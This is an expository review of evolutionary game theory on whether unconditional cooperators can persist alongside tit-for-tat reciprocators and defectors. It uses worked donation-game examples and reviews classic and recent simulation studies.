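# Can unconditional cooperators survive among reciprocators and defectors? Results from evolutionary game theory and simulation

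## The game, the strategies and what survival means

Evolutionary game theory uses mathematics to study populations in which members follow fixed rules for dealing with one another and the rules that earn more become more common. John Maynard Smith and George Price founded it more than fifty years ago to explain why fighting animals often hold back. Researchers have since used it heavily to study how cooperation can last when cheats earn more. One standard answer is that reciprocators, who help those who have helped them and stop helping those who have not, can survive among cheats.

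Unconditional cooperators help in every encounter, whatever the other player did before, and never retaliate. Simple arithmetic shows that they die out when everyone else defects. Their fate is harder to predict when the population also contains reciprocators, because reciprocators may hold defectors in check for everyone. Much then depends on who meets whom, what players know about each other and whether they can leave an interaction. The answer also depends on what "survive" means, since researchers use the word in at least three ways.

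### The game

Most of this work uses the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied at RAND in 1950 and Albert Tucker later turned into a story about two prisoners. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets a reward R. If both defect, each gets a lower payoff P. If only one defects, the defector gets the temptation payoff T and the cooperator gets the "sucker's payoff" S. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Each player then earns more by defecting, whatever the partner does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Most authors also require 2R > T + S, so that a pair does better by cooperating steadily than by taking turns exploiting each other.

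The donation game is the simplest version. As *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* defines it, a cooperator incurs a cost c to give the partner a larger benefit b, while a defector incurs no cost and gives nothing. So T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c. These payoffs satisfy R + P = T + S, a condition that *Adaptive dynamics of direct reciprocity with N rounds of memory* (2024) calls "equal gains from switching". This means that cooperating lowers a player's payoff by c whether or not the partner cooperates. Other prisoner's dilemmas lack this property. With the payoffs that the political scientist Robert Axelrod made standard (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 2 against a cooperator and by 1 against a defector.

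Reciprocity requires repeated play, so after each round the same pair plays again with probability w, the continuation probability. A pairing therefore lasts 1/(1 − w) rounds on average. Its length has to be uncertain because if both players knew which round was the last, they would have no reason to cooperate in it, so they would have none in the round before, and so on back to the first round.

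The running example uses b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.9. The payoffs in each round are then T = 3, R = 2, P = 0 and S = −1, and a pair plays ten rounds on average. The analysis starts with three strategies. The unconditional cooperator (ALLC) always cooperates, and the unconditional defector (ALLD) always defects. Tit-for-tat (TFT) cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. It is the best-known reciprocator, a player whose help depends on how the partner has behaved. The table gives the expected total payoff for the player named on the left.

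| | against ALLC | against TFT | against ALLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | 20 | 20 | −10 |
| TFT | 20 | 20 | −1 |
| ALLD | 30 | 3 | 0 |

ALLC and TFT behave identically when they play each other, and each earns 2 a round, for a total of 20. Against ALLD, ALLC loses 1 in each of the ten rounds and gets nothing back, while TFT loses 1 in the first round and then stops helping, so ALLD gains only 3 from it.

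That difference is why TFT can keep defectors out. A lone ALLD player among TFT players totals 3, while each of them totals 20. In general, TFT resists ALLD when (b − c)/(1 − w) > b, which simplifies to w > c/b. In the example, w is 0.9 and c/b is one third. ALLC cannot keep defectors out at any value of w, because a lone defector among ALLC players totals 30 to their 20, and longer games widen the gap. *Partners and rivals in direct reciprocity* (Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak, 2018) suggests the word "submissive" for strategies like ALLC, whose players never earn more than their partner.

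### How selection acts on a population

The oldest model of selection is the replicator dynamics, a set of equations for a population so large that chance has no effect. If a strategy makes up a share x of the population and earns payoff f, and the average payoff is φ, its share changes at the rate x(f − φ). Strategies that earn more than average grow, and those that earn less shrink.

The outcome often depends on each strategy's starting share. Suppose a population contains only TFT and ALLD players, and a share y of them play TFT. TFT players earn 20y − (1 − y) and ALLD players earn 3y, so TFT grows if y starts above 1/18, about 6 percent, and disappears if it starts below. Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues, in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, call such a threshold an invasion barrier.

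Real populations are finite, so chance affects which strategies spread. The usual model is the Moran process, described in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* (García and Traulsen, 2025). The population keeps a constant size N. At each step, one individual reproduces, with a chance that rises with its payoff, and its offspring replaces an individual picked at random. The offspring normally inherits the parent's strategy, but with a small probability it mutates to a random one. The modeller also sets the intensity of selection, which is how strongly payoffs affect the chance of reproducing.

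A single mutant in such a population may vanish or may spread until everyone descends from it. The probability that it takes over is its fixation probability. A mutant that earns the same as everybody else has a fixation probability of 1/N, and selection favours a mutant whose fixation probability is higher. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* gives an example with one TFT player among 99 defectors. Its fixation probability is 0.013, slightly above the neutral 0.01, because in that example a TFT player earns the mutual-defection payoff against defectors and more than that against its own kind. An ALLC mutant does worse than a neutral one. If the payoffs of the running example make up a thousandth of fitness, a lone ALLC player among 99 defectors takes over with a probability of about 0.006. Such takeovers are unlikely, but they do happen over a long enough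 run.

When two strategies earn identical payoffs, selection favors neither, and their shares change at random, a process called neutral drift. In a population without defectors, ALLC and TFT both earn 20, so drift can make ALLC common enough for defectors to survive by exploiting it.

Implementation errors break that tie. A player who means to cooperate sometimes defects by accident. If both players use TFT, one slip makes the partner defect in the next round, which makes the first player defect in the round after, and the two keep alternating defections until another error interrupts the pattern. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry, two TFT players in a very long game average (T + R + P + S)/4 per round at any error rate below one half, however small, just as if both had chosen at random. In the running example that is 1 a round instead of 2.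 With only ten rounds and rare errors, the loss is much smaller. When one of two ALLC players slips, the pair loses a single round's benefit and keeps cooperating. Errors therefore give unconditional cooperators an advantage over tit-for-tat players wherever defectors are rare.

The last concept is evolutionary stability. Under Maynard Smith's definition, a common strategy is evolutionarily stable against a rare one if it earns more against itself than the rare strategy earns against it, or if those payoffs are equal and it earns more against the rare strategy than the rare strategy earns against itself. In the table, ALLD is stable because it earns 0 against itself, while ALLC earns −10 against it and TFT earns −1. TFT is stable against ALLD but only neutrally stable against ALLC, because the two tie on both comparisons and ALLC neither gains nor loses by entering. ALLC is not stable, because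 it earns 20 against itself while ALLD earns 30 against it. For finite populations, Nowak and Sasaki's group propose two conditions: a single mutant must have lower fitness than the residents, and its fixation probability must be below 1/N.

### Unconditional cooperators alone with defectors

Suppose a population contains only ALLC and ALLD players, who meet at random. Let x be the share of ALLC. An ALLC player's expected payoff is 20x − 10(1 − x), or 30x − 10, and an ALLD player's is 30x. The defector earns 10 more at every value of x, because both receive the same help from cooperators but only the cooperator gives up 10 points by helping for ten rounds. Under the replicator dynamics, the ratio of cooperators to defectors therefore shrinks at a constant exponential rate until the cooperators are gone. The average payoff in the population is 20x, so in a population that starts at 99 percent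 ALLC it falls from 19.8 to 0.

In any prisoner's dilemma, a defector earns xT + (1 − x)P per round and a cooperator earns xR + (1 − x)S. Since T > R and P > S, the defector always earns more. Repeating the game does not help the cooperators, because neither strategy reacts to earlier moves and every round is the same. Cooperators do slightly worse in a small population, because a cooperator cannot play against itself and so meets one fewer cooperator than a defector does. The defector's advantage per round becomes c + b/(N − 1), which is about 1.16 in a population of 20.

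The argument assumes that players meet at random, and it fails if cooperators meet one another often enough. It also assumes that the population contains only ALLC and ALLD. If TFT players are added at share y, and z is the share of ALLD, then ALLC earns 30(x + y) − 10, ALLD earns 30x + 3y, and the difference between them is 27y − 10. So ALLC players out-earn defectors whenever TFT makes up more than 10/27 of the population, about 37 percent, however many ALLC players there are. This advantage comes from the TFT players, who reduce defectors' earnings by refusing to keep cooperating with them.

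A player in that position is a second-order free rider, someone who cooperates but leaves the work or cost of sanctioning defectors to others. (An ordinary free rider does not cooperate at all.) Whether a second-order free rider gains by this depends on the cost of sanctioning. In the running example, sanctioning benefits the player who does it, because refusing to help a defector saves the cost of helping. TFT players therefore earn 9z more than ALLC players whenever defectors are present. ALLC players do better if reciprocating has a cost of its own, such as the effort of tracking a partner's moves or the feuds that follow from errors, and defectors are rare enough for that cost to outweigh the savings.

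### Three senses of survival

In the strictest sense, a strategy survives if it resists invasion, meaning that rare newcomers cannot spread once nearly everyone uses it. ALLC fails this test in the plain repeated game, as the figures above show. But if mutation can produce any strategy, every strategy fails some version of the test. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* explains why. For any strategy in equilibrium, there is a neutral mutant that can drift in and allow another strategy to invade that could not have done so alone. Hilbe and colleagues add that these indirect invasions are always possible unless players make mistakes with some positive probability. Whether a strategy resists invasion therefore depends on which invaders are considered. García and Traulsen point out that the usual set of ALLC, TFT and ALLD is biased because it contains two cooperative strategies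 and only one uncooperative one. When they included every strategy that conditions on the opponent's last move, cooperation in their simulations fell modestly but noticeably.

A weaker sense of survival is coexistence, in which the strategy keeps a stable share of the population alongside others. *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Toupo, Rand and Strogatz, 2014) models an infinite population playing an infinitely long game, which almost always ends up as a mixture of TFT and ALLC with the defectors extinct. This mixture is not stable, because its proportions depend entirely on where the population started and nothing restores them after a disturbance. When the researchers reduced TFT players' payoffs by any small amount for the complexity of their strategy, the mixture collapsed and ALLD took over. They then let some TFT players mutate into ALLC. For some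 combinations of payoff reduction and mutation rate, all three strategies settled at fixed proportions, to which the population returned after a small disturbance. This is stable coexistence, although mutation supplied some of the unconditional cooperators and a large enough invasion of defectors would still have ended it.

In a finite population without mutation, no mixture of strategies lasts forever, because one strategy eventually takes over by chance. Modellers of finite populations therefore include mutation and measure how much of the time each strategy is common.

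The weakest sense of survival is recurrence, in which the strategy repeatedly dies back, perhaps almost to nothing, and later becomes common again. *Evolutionary cycles of cooperation and defection* reports a population that moves from ALLD to TFT to ALLC and back to ALLD, so unconditional cooperators decline at the end of each cycle and return in the next. Mutation alone will keep producing a few ALLC players in any population, even one where they cannot last, so recurrence counts as survival only if the strategy regularly rises well above the level that mutation supplies. The useful measure is its average share over a long time.

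A strategy can pass one of these tests and fail the others. Claims that unconditional cooperators can or cannot survive among defectors often contradict each other only because they are based on different tests.

### Four ways to respond to a defector

Unconditional cooperators and reciprocators differ in how they respond to a defection. A player has four basic choices. It can keep helping, defect back (retaliation), give up some of its own payoff to reduce the defector's (costly punishment), or refuse the defector future help, partnership or membership without taking anything from it (exclusion).

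The table shows one round of the running example against a partner who defects. For costly punishment, the player withholds help and gives up 1 to impose a fine of 1, the values García and Traulsen use in one of their simulations. For exclusion, each player who stays out of the game receives an outside option worth 0.5, an invented figure.

| Response | Responder's payoff | Defector's payoff |
|---|---|---|
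| Continued help | −1 | 3 |
| Defecting back | 0 | 0 |
| Costly punishment | −1 | −1 |
| Exclusion | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Only costly punishment leaves the defector worse off than if the two players had never met. But defectors can also punish cooperators if the rules allow it. García and Traulsen review some simulations in which any player can fine any other, including those who sit the game out, and cooperation collapses in these simulations.

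Defecting back is much milder. In the donation game it only withholds help, and takes nothing the partner already had. The name "punishment" for the payoff P can mislead, since P is zero in this game, the same payoff two strangers get by ignoring each other. If the outside option is also worth zero, the table's rows for exclusion and defecting back are identical, so a defector fares the same against an excluder as against a retaliator. Retaliation and exclusion differ only if the model contains something beyond two players and a choice between helping and not helping.

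One such addition is an outside option, the payoff a player gets in a round it does not play. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an "optional" prisoner's dilemma in which either player can decline to play, and both then receive an amount between P and R, which is better for both than mutual defection. Even an outside option with a payoff of zero makes some difference, because tit-for-tat retaliates a round late. If the partner defects once and then goes back to cooperating, the retaliation falls in a round when the partner is cooperating, so the partner loses 1 while the retaliator gains 3. If the retaliator had sat out that round instead, both would have received zero.

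Changing partners has a similar effect. A player who can leave a defector can spend its remaining rounds with someone else, whereas a retaliator stays and both players earn zero. The benefit of leaving depends on which partners are available and on whether the abandoned defector finds a new victim just as easily.

Finally, players may decide whether to help strangers based on reputation. An onlooker sees the same act whether a player refuses to help a cheat or an honest player, so the population needs a rule to distinguish justified refusal from defection. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006), in *Stern-Judging*, found that evolution in their model favoured one such rule. Under this rule, players earn a good reputation by helping someone in good standing or refusing someone in bad standing, and a bad one by doing the opposite. The rule protects the reputation of players who refuse to help cheats,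 but unconditional cooperators lose their good reputation each time they help someone in bad standing.

### Two kinds of non-retaliator

"Never retaliates" can therefore describe two kinds of player. The strict non-retaliator, ALLC, keeps helping whatever happens. The other kind never defects on anyone it deals with, but may refuse to deal. One example is the Discriminating Altruist, which John Batali and the philosopher Philip Kitcher studied in the optional game. It cooperates with every player who has never defected against it and declines to play with the rest. Another is out-for-tat (OFT), which cooperates until its partner defects and then leaves.

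Models in the literature test both kinds of player. ALLC can be exploited for as long as the game lasts, so its survival depends on other players retaliating against defectors or on whom it plays with. A player who can refuse to play limits its loss to about the first defection, and its prospects depend on how much payoff it loses by refusing and on whether defectors can find new partners.

Shunners, who help players in good standing and refuse to help those in bad standing, are a borderline case of non-retaliators. In the donation game, refusing to help is the same move a defector makes, so whether shunners count as non-retaliators depends on whether one looks at the move or the reason for it. In a model with reputations, the rules can take the reason into account and treat a shunner's refusal as a different act from a defector's, with different consequences for the player who refuses.

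## Early simulations and the drift of unconditional cooperators

### Mouse and Retaliator

Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, asked whether restrained fighting, such as male snakes wrestling without using their fangs, could benefit the individual animal. Biologists used to explain such restraint as good for the species, because fights to the death would injure too many animals. Maynard Smith and Price doubted this explanation because selection between groups works only in special circumstances. They simulated fights on a computer between animals with five different strategies.

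In each contest two animals move in turn. A move can be conventional (a display, or harmless wrestling), dangerous, or a retreat, which ends the contest and hands the opponent the win. Each dangerous move has a 10 percent chance of seriously injuring the opponent, and an injured animal has to retreat. The winner gets 60 points. A serious injury costs 100, a dangerous move that only scratches costs its victim 2, and each uninjured animal gets up to 20 for the time and energy a short contest saves. The animals remember nothing from earlier contests. The strategies are:

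- Mouse makes only conventional moves and retreats at the opponent's first dangerous one.
- Hawk makes dangerous moves until an injury stops it or the opponent retreats.
- Bully attacks, turns conventional if the opponent attacks back, and retreats at a second attack.
- Retaliator makes conventional moves but answers every dangerous move with another.
- Prober-Retaliator behaves like Retaliator, except that 5 percent of the time it tries an unprovoked dangerous move. It goes back to conventional moves if the opponent retaliates and keeps attacking if not.

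The computer ran 2,000 contests for each of the fifteen pairings. Each column of the table gives one strategy's average payoff against the opponents listed on the left.

| Opponent | Mouse earns | Hawk earns | Bully earns | Retaliator earns | Prober-Retaliator earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 29.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 29.0 | 56.7 |
| Hawk | 19.5 | −19.5 | 4.9 | −22.3 | −20.1 |
| Bully | 19.5 | 74.6 | 41.5 | 57.1 | 59.4 |
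| Retaliator | 29.0 | −18.1 | 11.9 | 29.0 | 26.9 |
| Prober-Retaliator | 17.2 | −18.9 | 11.2 | 23.1 | 21.9 |

Mouse and Retaliator earn the same against each other because they differ only in how they answer a dangerous move, and neither ever makes the first one. Two such animals display at each other until one reaches its preset limit and gives up, so each wins about half the time and averages 29.0, close to half the prize.

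Retaliation in this model means injuring the opponent, whereas tit-for-tat refuses to help. Against a Hawk, a Retaliator averages −22.3 because it stays and risks injury, while a Mouse runs away and collects 19.5, nearly all of it the bonus for a short contest. Retaliating is therefore a form of costly punishment, since it leaves the animal 41.8 points worse off than running away and cuts the Hawk's payoff from 80.0 to −18.1. Mice benefit from living among fewer Hawks but leave the fighting to others. Against Bullies, which back down when the opponent hits back, a Retaliator averages 57.1 and a Mouse 19.5. A few Hawks in the population therefore favour Mouse over Retaliator, while a few Bullies do the reverse.

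Maynard Smith and Price called Retaliator evolutionarily stable because no other strategy does better in a population of Retaliators, "though Mouse does equally well". Their exact definition, later in the article, also requires Retaliator to earn more against Mouse than Mouse earns against itself. Both payoffs are 29.0, so by that definition Retaliator is not stable and Mouse can drift in.

Maynard Smith and Price noted that if Mice make up more than 7 percent of the population, Prober-Retaliators replace Retaliators as the main type. In the table, probing gains 27.7 points against a Mouse and loses 2.1 against a Retaliator, so it is advantageous once Mice exceed 2.1/29.8 of the population. The same arithmetic shows that more aggressive strategies can enter as Mice become more common. In a mixture of Mice and Retaliators, where everybody averages 29.0, a lone Bully does better than that once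 Mice exceed about 25 percent, and a lone Hawk does once they exceed about 48 percent. Maynard Smith and Price add that real populations always contain some young, old, sick or injured animals that behave like Mice for non-genetic reasons.

The advantage of limited fighting depends on the simulation's parameters. If a dangerous move injures the opponent 90 percent of the time, whoever strikes first usually wins and Hawk becomes stable. Hawk also wins if retreating reduces fitness as much as a serious injury does, as it might in a species whose males get only one fight in a lifetime. Mouse does as well as it does because running away does it little harm, but an unconditional cooperator in the donation game never runs away.

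### Axelrod's tournaments

A few years later, Axelrod invited game theorists to submit computer programs that would play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another (Axelrod 1984, *The Evolution of Cooperation*). Fourteen people from economics, psychology, sociology, political science and mathematics did so, and he added a program that moved at random. Each program played every other program and a copy of itself for 200 moves, and the whole tournament ran five times to reduce the effect of chance (Tesfatsion 2003, *Notes on Axelrod's Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma (IPD) Tournaments*). Tit-for-tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, won. Axelrod published the results and invited new entries. He received 62 from six countries, many from computer hobbyists, and tit-for-tat won again.

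A tournament of this kind counts every program once, so a program can score well by exploiting weak entries that would not last long in an evolving population. Axelrod therefore ran what he called an ecological simulation, using the scores that the 63 programs (the 62 entries and the random one) had already earned against each other. He gave every program an equal share of an imaginary population and let its share in the next generation depend on its average score against the current mix. No new programs could enter, and there was no mutation.

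Most of the low-ranking programs were "not nice", Axelrod's term for programs that sometimes defect first, and they were gone within about 200 generations. Programs that put up with defection died out as well. One program that was not nice, which had come eighth in the tournament, did well while there were still programs to exploit. By about the four hundredth generation, the only other programs left were those that retaliated immediately after a defection. The exploiter's share then fell steeply, and it had disappeared by the thousandth generation.

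The running example shows a simple version of the same process. Suppose a population starts with equal shares of ALLC, TFT and ALLD. ALLC players score 10, ALLD players 11 and TFT players 13, against an average of 11.3, so at first only TFT grows. As ALLC players become scarcer, defectors lose their main source of points and decline as well. Under the replicator dynamics, ALLD eventually dies out, leaving TFT at 71 percent and ALLC at 29 percent. ALLC survives because ALLD does so badly against TFT that it dies out first. Axelrod's eighth-placed program must also have scored reasonably well against many retaliators, which probably explains why it could outlast its victims.

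Once the last exploiter had gone, every remaining program cooperated with every other on every move. They all earned the same, so their shares stayed fixed. A program that always cooperated would have done as well as tit-for-tat if added at that point. Axelrod neither added one nor later reintroduced defectors, so the simulation could not show how stable its final population was.

### How defectors return

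Suppose a population consists of TFT players and a share x of ALLC players, with no defectors and no errors. Everyone earns (b − c)/(1 − w), so x changes only by neutral drift. Now let one ALLD player enter. It earns b in every round against an ALLC player, for a total of b/(1 − w), and it earns b only once against a TFT player. It does better than the residents if

xb/(1 − w) + (1 − x)b > (b − c)/(1 − w).

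Multiplying both sides by 1 − w and simplifying gives wb(1 − x) < c, which is the same as

x > 1 − c/(wb).

In the running example, the right-hand side is 17/27, or about 0.63. When ALLC exceeds that share, TFT players make up less than 10/27 of the population, the same share below which defectors out-earn unconditional cooperators. The threshold rises with the value of help. If b were 10 instead of 3, defectors could invade only once ALLC passed 89 percent. The threshold falls when games are shorter. With b = 3 and w = 0.4, a pair plays fewer than two rounds on average, and defectors can invade once ALLC passes 17 percent.

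Below the threshold, a small group of defectors earns less than everyone else and shrinks. While the defectors last, TFT players earn a little more than ALLC players because they lose less to defectors. Each failed invasion therefore shifts the population towards TFT, but only slightly if the invasion is small. If defectors suddenly make up 20 percent of a population that was half ALLC and half TFT, they still die out, but ALLC falls to 38 percent.

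Above the threshold the defectors spread, though they do not always win. Write y for TFT's share and z for ALLD's. In the running example the replicator dynamics then reduce to a simple rule for TFT:

rate of change of y = yz(18y − 1).

As long as there are any defectors, TFT grows if it has more than 1/18 of the population and shrinks if it has less, however the rest is divided between ALLC and ALLD. In general, this threshold is c(1 − w)/(w(b − c)). So when a few defectors enter a population with too many unconditional cooperators, the defectors and TFT both grow while ALLC shrinks. Eventually the defectors have too few unconditional cooperators left to exploit, and TFT drives them out. The table shows the results from different starting points, with a very small number of defectors entering each time.

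| ALLC share before defectors enter | Highest share defectors reach | ALLC share at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | they shrink from the start | about 60% |
| 70% | 4% | 54% |
| 80% | 30% | 31% |
| 90% | 79% | 1% |
| 95% | 100% | 0% |

Cooperation ends for good only in the last row, because TFT starts at 5 percent, just under the 1/18 (5.6 percent) it needs. In the middle rows, the invasion removes many of the unconditional cooperators (ALLC) who made it possible. This leaves ALLC below the threshold, so the population is safe from invasion until ALLC drifts back up. The collapse is worse when ALLC has drifted further beforehand.

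TFT is therefore not evolutionarily stable. ALLD cannot invade a population of TFT players directly, but ALLC ties with TFT and can drift in, and ALLD can invade once ALLC is common enough. Any other rule that never defects first has the same problem in an error-free game, because its players behave exactly like ALLC players until a defector appears.

### Cycles driven by mutation

The replicator dynamics leave out chance, so under them ALLC's share would stay constant and the drift described above could not happen. A cost of reciprocating changes ALLC's share even without chance, but in only one direction.

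In the infinitely long game that Toupo and colleagues model, TFT players lose a small amount k per round because their strategy is more complex. With no defectors around, ALLC players therefore earn k more than TFT players, and their share keeps rising. With Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, ALLD can invade once ALLC's share passes one half, because a defector earns 5 from each ALLC partner and 1 from each TFT partner, and so averages more than the 3 that cooperators earn. The defectors who then spread hurt ALLC players more than TFT players, which gives the advantage back to TFT.

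These forces balance at one mixture, in which ALLD has share k, TFT has (2 − k)/4 and ALLC has the rest. If k is 0.04, the mixture is 4 percent ALLD, 49 percent TFT and 47 percent ALLC. After any small disturbance, the population cycles around this unstable mixture in widening swings until TFT becomes so rare that ALLD takes over permanently.

Mutation can stop the swings from growing. Toupo and colleagues let a small fraction μ of one strategy's offspring switch to another, and for some values of k and μ the population settled into a limit cycle, a loop that repeats indefinitely and to which the population returns after a small disturbance. A theorem rules out limit cycles for any three strategies under the replicator dynamics alone, so these cycles depend on mutation. In every cycle, TFT replaces ALLD, ALLC replaces TFT, and ALLD comes back.

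The kind of mutation mattered little. Toupo and colleagues found stable cycles for each of the six ways that one of the three strategies can mutate into another, including those that never produce a new TFT player. The cycles also exist for arbitrarily small k and μ, provided the two are in a suitable proportion. They conjecture that any pattern of mutation would produce stable cycles, but beyond the simplest patterns they have checked only a handful.

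Unconditional cooperators do well in these cycles. In one example, with k = 0.04 and 8 percent of defectors' offspring becoming ALLC, defectors are almost absent except during brief spikes, and ALLC and TFT together make up most of the population most of the time. ALLC grows between the spikes because its players avoid the cost that TFT players bear, so it survives by recurring in each cycle. Mutation from ALLD cannot be the main reason ALLC is common, since defectors are rare for most of the cycle.

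Toupo and colleagues give details for two of the one-way mutations, TFT into ALLC and ALLD into ALLC. In both cases the cycle exists alongside a state in which nearly everyone defects, and a population that starts with too many defectors ends up in that state. If k and μ are too large, the cycle disappears and defectors take over from almost any start. Cooperation is more secure when every strategy mutates into both of the others at the same rate, because for some values of k and μ the population then reaches the cycle wherever it starts.

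When players occasionally make mistakes, ALLC has an advantage over TFT even without a complexity cost. Baek, Yi and Jeong (2017), in *Duality between cooperation and defection in the presence of tit-for-tat*, found that a little mutation can then hold all three strategies at fixed shares.

### Do unconditional cooperators weaken the group?

Unconditional cooperators increase what defectors earn. In the running example, replacing a TFT player with an ALLC player raises a defector's earnings from that partner from 3 to 30. Suppose 10 percent of a population are defectors. If everyone else plays TFT, a defector earns 2.7 and a TFT player 17.9. If the other 90 percent are half TFT and half ALLC, a defector earns 14.85, a TFT player still earns 17.9, and an ALLC player earns 17. Defectors still earn the least and decline, but much more slowly.

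The group as a whole earns more in the second case, averaging 17.2 compared with 16.4. When a player helps a defector, the helper loses 1 and the defector gains 3, so the population gains 2. Unconditional cooperators therefore raise the group's total payoff at a given moment. They harm the group by weakening selection against defectors, but the harm becomes serious only when ALLC passes the threshold. TFT players do not lose income directly from the presence of ALLC players, since TFT and ALLC partners both always cooperate with them.

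This comparison involves a single kind of reciprocator, but real reciprocators may differ in how much they give and what they demand in return. David Levine argued that people in bargaining and public goods experiments respond to how altruistic their opponents seem, so neither self-interest nor altruism explains their behavior. Rajiv Sethi and E. Somanathan showed that many kinds of reciprocal preference can survive selection, but suspected that fewer would survive if reciprocators competed with each other. Danielson (2002), in *Competition among cooperators*, tested this in several games with agent-based models, which simulate each member of a population separately.

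Danielson found that a population needs reciprocity to reach the best level of cooperation, but that reciprocity does not guarantee it. Reciprocity is also necessary in the simpler model, where ALLC cannot hold off defectors without TFT. On whether reciprocity is enough, Danielson's simulations produced results that the simpler model cannot. In some, agents competed to occupy the "moral high ground". In others, preferences went through unstable cycles, or hierarchies formed in which some cooperators exploited others.

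The hierarchies matter most for unconditional cooperators (ALLC), who never retaliate. In an error-free population of ALLC, reciprocators (TFT) and defectors (ALLD), reciprocators never defect on ALLC players, so only defectors can exploit them. If reciprocators can also exploit partners who let them, ALLC players would be the easiest targets and would not be safe even in a population without defectors.

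## Cycles of defection, tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation in finite populations

Under the replicator dynamics, the modeller has to decide how far ALLC has spread and when to introduce defectors. In a finite population, chance and mutation determine both. In *Evolutionary cycles of cooperation and defection* (2005), Lorens Imhof, Drew Fudenberg and Martin Nowak modelled such a population with ALLC, ALLD and TFT, and calculated how much of the time each strategy would prevail.

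### The cycle

Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak subtracted a small complexity cost from the payoff of TFT players, as Toupo and colleagues later did. This makes ALLD the only strict equilibrium, meaning the only strategy that earns more against itself than any rival earns against it. From theory for infinitely large populations, one would therefore expect defection to win.

Mutation is so rare in their model that each mutant's descendants either die out or take over before the next mutant appears, and the population nearly always consists of a single strategy. Fudenberg and Imhof (2004) proved this for a broad class of processes in *Imitation Processes with Small Mutations*. The long-run shares of the strategies then depend only on the fixation probabilities, which are the chances that a single mutant of one strategy takes over a population of another.

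The population follows the familiar cycle from ALLD to TFT to ALLC and back. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak were surprised to find that the time average can be concentrated entirely on TFT, even though TFT is not an equilibrium.

The running example shows how this can happen. Suppose TFT costs 0.01 a round, and fitness rises exponentially with the average payoff per round, so that earning 1 more multiplies a player's chance of reproducing by about 2.7. In a population of 20, the three steps of the cycle have these probabilities for each suitable mutant:

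- A TFT mutant takes over a population of defectors with probability 0.14.
- An ALLC mutant takes over a population of TFT players with probability 0.055.
- An ALLD mutant takes over a population of ALLC players with probability 0.69.

Defectors almost never replace TFT directly, and ALLC almost never replaces ALLD. Since the population moves nearly always in one direction, it must complete each step equally often. Writing s for the share of time a strategy holds the population, this means

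0.14 × s(ALLD) ≈ 0.055 × s(TFT) ≈ 0.69 × s(ALLC).

The share of time the population spends at each strategy is therefore roughly proportional to how many mutants that strategy outlasts. On average, TFT outlasts about 36 mutants, ALLD about 15 and ALLC fewer than 3. ALLD can be replaced even though it is a strict equilibrium, because strictness guarantees only that a lone mutant does worse than the residents. In a population of 20, three TFT players are enough to earn more than the defectors, and their number reaches three by chance fairly often.

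The table gives the shares for larger populations and longer games, including the occasional step backwards.

| Population | w | TFT players needed to out-earn defectors | ALLD's share of time | TFT's share | ALLC's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.9 | 3 | 26% | 69% | 5% |
| 100 | 0.9 | 8 | 26% | 72% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 63 | 95% | 5% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 12 | 30% | 69% | 1% |

In a population of 1,000 playing ten-round games, selection works against TFT until it reaches 63 players. TFT reaches that number so rarely that the population consists of ALLD almost all the time. In games of about 100 rounds, the first-round loss to a defector matters less, and TFT is again the most common strategy. The result favouring TFT therefore depends on games being long enough for the population size.

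ALLC does poorly in every row of the table, holding the population at most 5 percent of the time, compared with a third if payoffs made no difference. It survives in the sense that it returns in every cycle, and mutation this rare supplies almost no ALLC players by itself. Raising the cost of TFT helps ALLC only a little, because anything that makes it easier for ALLC to replace TFT also brings defectors back sooner. At a cost of 0.1 a round in the population of 20, ALLC's share rises to 7 percent, while TFT falls to 45 percent and ALLD rises to 48 percent.

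García and Traulsen (2025) warned against using this model to explain why cooperation evolves, because its set of strategies is biased towards cooperation. Despite this bias, ALLC ends up far below its neutral share.

### What errors change

Errors give ALLC an advantage even without the complexity cost, which is an assumption about how hard TFT is to play. *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?* (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2007) drops the cost, makes the game infinitely long and lets every player make the wrong move with a small probability.

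Feuds then cut two TFT players' earnings to (b − c)/2 each per round, half what they would earn from steady cooperation. But an ALLC player and a TFT player return to cooperation within two rounds if either makes an error. The next table applies the 2007 article's formulas to the running example, with errors in 1 percent of moves. Each figure is the per-round payoff to the player named on the left.

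| | against ALLC | against TFT | against ALLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | 1.98 | 1.95 | −0.96 |
| TFT | 1.99 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| ALLD | 2.96 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

When players make errors, a lone ALLC player among TFT players earns almost twice what they do, so selection favours it. In the error-free game, ALLC could enter only by neutral drift. The advantage hardly shrinks as errors become rarer, provided the game is long enough for cycles of retaliation between TFT players to start and end.

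When nearly everyone plays ALLC, TFT earns slightly more than ALLC (1.99 against 1.98), because a TFT player responds to a partner's mistake by withholding help once, which saves c. Without defectors, the two strategies would settle at about 99 percent ALLC and 1 percent TFT. Defectors can invade at a much lower share of ALLC, and a defector who enters this population earns about 2.9 a round.

*Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* (2016) models a finite population with errors, in which a single TFT mutant among 99 defectors takes over with probability 0.013. The model includes ALLC, ALLD, TFT and anti-tit-for-tat, which does the opposite of what its partner last did. The population consists of defectors 61.9 percent of the time. This is because it takes two TFT players to have an advantage among defectors, while a single ALLC player has an advantage among TFT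 players and a single defector has one among ALLC players. ALLD remained the most common strategy under both weak and strong selection.

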